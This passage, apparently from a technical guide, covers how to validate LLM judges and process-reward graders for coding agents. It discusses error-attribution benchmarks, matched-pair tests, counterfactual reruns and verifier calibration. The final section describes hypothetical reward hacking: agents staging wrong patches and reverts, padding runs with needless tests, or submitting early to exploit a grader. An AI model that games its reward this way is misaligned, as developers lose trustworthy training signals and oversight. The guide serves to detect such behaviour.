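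To run this check, a developer can put each action and its result under one step number and have the judge quote the action it identifies as the mistake, which rules out a numbering error. The check is most revealing on runs where the error message appears long after the mistake, like the one in which an agent built a website in the wrong folder. A judge that picks the step containing the error message has identified the symptom instead of the cause. Both refinements are untested.

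### Step-level accuracy

A judge can give a plausible account of a failure and still point to the wrong step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. On the hand-crafted part of the data, GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.4% of runs and the right step in 3.5%. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues repeated the test on random halves of those runs, it scored 59.77% for agents and 6.90% for steps. A random guess would find the step 5.1% of the time.

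Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model is not enough to solve the problem. In the same study, GPT-5 found the right step in 4.6% of the hand-crafted runs when it read the whole log in one prompt. The best of six prompting methods raised this to 25.3%. A rule that always picks the longest step scored 19.5%. Each test set has only 29 runs, so one run changes the score by 3.4 points. Even so, a judge that cannot clearly beat such a rule is not ready for use.

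*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test, with 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and the researchers' own method found it in 24.1%. Their method summarizes the log in segments, retrieves the suspicious steps in full, and checks whether an error was already present in an earlier instruction. On a 200-run subset, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.0% with a single prompt and 30.0% with this method.

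The benchmark includes 128 runs on SWE-bench Pro tasks. The single prompt found the right step in 1.6% of them, and the new method did so in 38.3%. Part of that lead may depend on the setup, in which agents with different roles pass each other written instructions that a coding agent working alone wouldn't leave.

These scores also reflect disagreement among people. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but a judge that matched the final labels 40% of the time would agree with people about as often as two annotators agree with each other.

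Some answer keys are also easy to exploit. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on several existing benchmarks. A developer should therefore score simple rules, such as always naming the last step or the longest step, alongside the judge.

A more basic problem for grading detours is that a judge could get a perfect score on these benchmarks and still mistake every useful failure for waste. LongRCA counts only errors that remain unrepaired at the end, and every run in both benchmarks failed. CodeTraceBench labels detours in successful runs, but its labels don't separate informative detours from careless ones, and CodeTracer's best model found only about half of the steps that annotators listed.

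A developer therefore needs some labels of their own. Two people could label 100 failed steps from the agent's recent runs, including runs that succeeded, as informative or wasted. The main figure to report is how often the judge calls an informative step wasted, because an agent trained on that error learns to stop testing. Measured on 100 informative steps, this rate has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points.

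### Matched pairs

A judge's agreement with labels does not show what its grades depend on. The judge might reward the test run in step 5 because it contains a traceback or because long outputs look like thorough work. A matched pair, two versions of the log that differ in only one thing, separates these possibilities.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why the unchanged version is necessary. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply could not have detected them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, so it must also have been flagging many correct runs. Subtracting the flag rate on the original runs reveals this. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged every fault of these types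 and none of 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its flag rate was 69 points higher on the faulty runs than on the originals, so the test checks the instructions as well as the model.

*BabelJudge* (2026) also tests judges with damaged copies of a run, including some with an altered tool result. Neither study tests whether a judge gives a failure credit for the information it provides. To test this, a developer can prepare three versions of step 5 and end each log there, so that the judge can't infer the answer from the agent's later actions.

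| Output of the test run in step 5 | What the agent learns | Expected information score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with a traceback that leads to serializer.py | The patch is wrong, and where to look next | Highest |
| Failure with an empty message | The patch is wrong | Lower |
| Failure with an equally long traceback through irrelevant files | The patch is wrong | Same as the empty message |

The irrelevant traceback controls for length, since *BabelJudge* lists a preference for longer runs as a known bias of judges. The empty version should still receive some credit, because even a failure with no details rules out the patch.

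If the judge also scores the decision to run the tests, that score should be the same in all three versions, because the agent chose the same command with the same knowledge each time. If the score rises with the quality of the traceback, the judge is grading the decision in hindsight.

Another useful pair differs in what the agent does after a command fails. In one version it reruns the command on identical code, and in the other it first makes a relevant change. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that judges have trouble telling these apart and tend to reward any retry, even a futile one.

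The test takes little compute because no agent has to run again. With 20 pairs built from different bugs, a judge that chose at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Some graders clearly fail even without running the test, because they score the versions the same. SWE-MILE's immediate reward for step 5 is zero in all three versions, and the coherence score in *AgentLens* is identical because the stages are identical.

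### Removing the step and rerunning the agent

A judge may recognize a traceback as good even though it made no difference to the agent. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) similarly argues that annotators may consistently call a step defective although it has no identifiable effect on the outcome. Determining whether a step affected the outcome requires an experiment.

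For step 5, the tester restores the project as it stood after the revert in step 6 and continues the run many times. Half of the continuations receive the full history. The other half receive the same history with the traceback replaced by a bare "tests failed" and with what it revealed removed from the agent's later reasoning. If the traceback helped, the first half should succeed more often. The same experiment on the rerun in step 7 should show no difference.

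Versions of this test exist for other kinds of steps. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results and replays the run from there. Canale and Soulis replace one action in a failed office-administration run and let the same agent continue five times. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help, they subtract the success rate of five continuations that keep the original action. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restarts software-engineering runs at chosen turns with a different action and uses the difference in outcome as a training reward. In its case studies, the credit depends on a single continuation per action, so two actions that each had a 50% chance of success would still have different outcomes half the time.

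Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about why an agent failed should rest on an executed counterfactual. They also describe two ways to get this wrong.

One mistake is to delete a step from the history but keep its changes to the files. If the tester deletes the wrong patch in step 4 from the log but leaves it in parser.py, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. The tester can safely delete steps 4 to 6 together, because the revert in those steps restored the code to its state before step 4.

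A tester may also wrongly assume that a run restored from a saved state behaves like the original. In one experiment, tools failed at random and a fixed program replaced the agent. Five restored copies of each saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The tester should therefore compare restored runs with the original, because comparing them only with each other can hide this fault.

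The main obstacle is cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Success without the step | Success with it | Runs per arm | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 | about 3,120 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 | about 770 |
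| 50% | 70% | about 90 | about 180 |

Few developers will pay for 770 runs to grade one step, so it makes more sense to test the grader on many steps at once. A tester could pick 40 failed steps that the grader scored high and 40 that it scored low, then run the agent 10 times with each step and 10 times without it. If the effects don't vary much from step to step, these 1,600 runs could detect an average effect of about 10 percentage points in either group, or a difference of about 14 points between the groups. If the high-scoring steps help no more than the low-scoring ones, the grader is not measuring usefulness to this agent.

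The traceback may matter even if removing it doesn't change the success rate. An agent that loses the traceback can often get it back by running the tests again, so it may succeed just as often but take longer. The tester should also compare how many steps each group needs to reach the fix.

### Testing the grader in its intended use

A grader that works for one purpose can fail at another. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a coding run and estimate the chance that its patch is correct. When two of these verifiers each picked the best of several attempts at a task, one raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points and the other by 4.5. When they were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, but the second made training unstable until it collapsed.

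Picking the best attempt depends only on which one ranks first, but training uses every score. Suppose two of four attempts pass, and each verifier's score is the reward. The advantages below use the formula from Song and colleagues, which takes each attempt's score and subtracts the average score of the other attempts.

| Attempt | Verifier A: score | Advantage | Verifier B: score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
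| Passes | 0.9 | +0.53 | 0.9 | +0.37 |
| Passes | 0.8 | +0.40 | 0.3 | −0.43 |
| Fails | 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.7 | +0.10 |
| Fails | 0.1 | −0.53 | 0.6 | −0.03 |

Both verifiers pick the same correct attempt. But training with verifier B discourages the other correct attempt and encourages one that failed.

Two further measures show the difference. AUC is the probability that a random passing run scores higher than a random failing one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.764 for the better of the two real verifiers and 0.669 for the other. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual pass rates. For example, a verifier is badly calibrated if only 60% of the runs it scores at 0.9 are correct. The better verifier's calibration error was 0.077, and the other's was 0.210.

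A poor verifier can do a lot of damage. In a later experiment, Shum and colleagues trained one agent on test results alone and another with a poorly calibrated verifier. The first solved 30.0% of Terminal-Bench tasks, and the second solved 15.0%. Adding a good verifier's score to the test results raised the success rate from 30.0% to 32.5% on Terminal-Bench and from 51.8% to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

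The poor verifiers were worse on both measures, so the experiments don't show which one matters more. The advantage formula suggests that separating good attempts from bad ones matters more, because a verifier that scored every run 0.2 too high would be badly calibrated, but the extra 0.2 would cancel out when the advantage is calculated. AUC should be calculated separately for each task, because a verifier can get a high overall figure just by telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help when training compares attempts at the same task.

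The same problem affects judges that intervene during a run. Canale and Soulis tested five models on diagnosing finished runs and on supervising live ones, where the model could replace one action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but was the weakest supervisor. A developer who wants live warnings should therefore test the judge on unfinished runs, including some that go on to succeed.

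The best way to test a grader meant as a training reward is to do short training runs on a small model, without the grader and with it at two or more weights. Testing more than one weight matters because a sound signal can do harm if its weight is too high, as SWE-MILE's results showed.

A grader that passes one check may need another later. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), an analysis of web agents, found that judges wrongly accepted a larger share of failed runs when the agent was more capable. One judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. Training makes an agent more capable, so the developer should periodically label a fresh sample of its runs to recheck the grader.

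### Watching what the trained agent does

An agent in training may find ways to raise its score that earlier checks didn't cover, such as failing on purpose. If a developer uses AgentProcessBench's labels as rewards, an agent that writes a plausible wrong patch, runs the tests and reverts the patch could earn 0, +1 and +1 for those steps, gaining two points from an unnecessary detour.

| Behaviour | What to count | Evidence so far |
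|---|---|---|
| Staged failures | Wrong edits and quick reverts on tasks the agent used to solve directly | No case in the training studies above |
| Needless tests | Exact repeats, and tests run after everything has passed | Judges reward unnecessary tool calls |
| Avoiding risky experiments | Failing tests before the fix, and success on hard tasks | A length penalty led to fewer turns and lower success |
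| Early submission | Runs with no test after the last edit, and unused budget in failed runs | Some process scores favour runs that stop early |

The evidence for needless tests comes from *Aligning Agents via Planning*, where judges often preferred agents that made irrelevant tool calls over agents that answered directly. The paper warns that an agent could pad its runs to exploit this preference, but it does not report a trained agent that did. The length penalty in *Beyond the Verdict* is the closest of these cases to a trained agent investigating too little, although it penalized length, not failed experiments.

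The developer should collect these counts on a fixed set of tasks before and after training, and compare them with the counts from an agent trained on the outcome alone. Without that comparison, the developer could easily blame the grader for changes that any training would cause. In the SWE-MILE experiments, for instance, outcome-only training also made runs longer.

It also helps to keep a second grader that training never uses, with different instructions and preferably a different model. If the training grader's score keeps rising while the second grader's score and the share of solved tasks stay flat, the agent has probably learned to exploit flaws in the first grader. The developer should read a sample of the runs with the largest gains before continuing.
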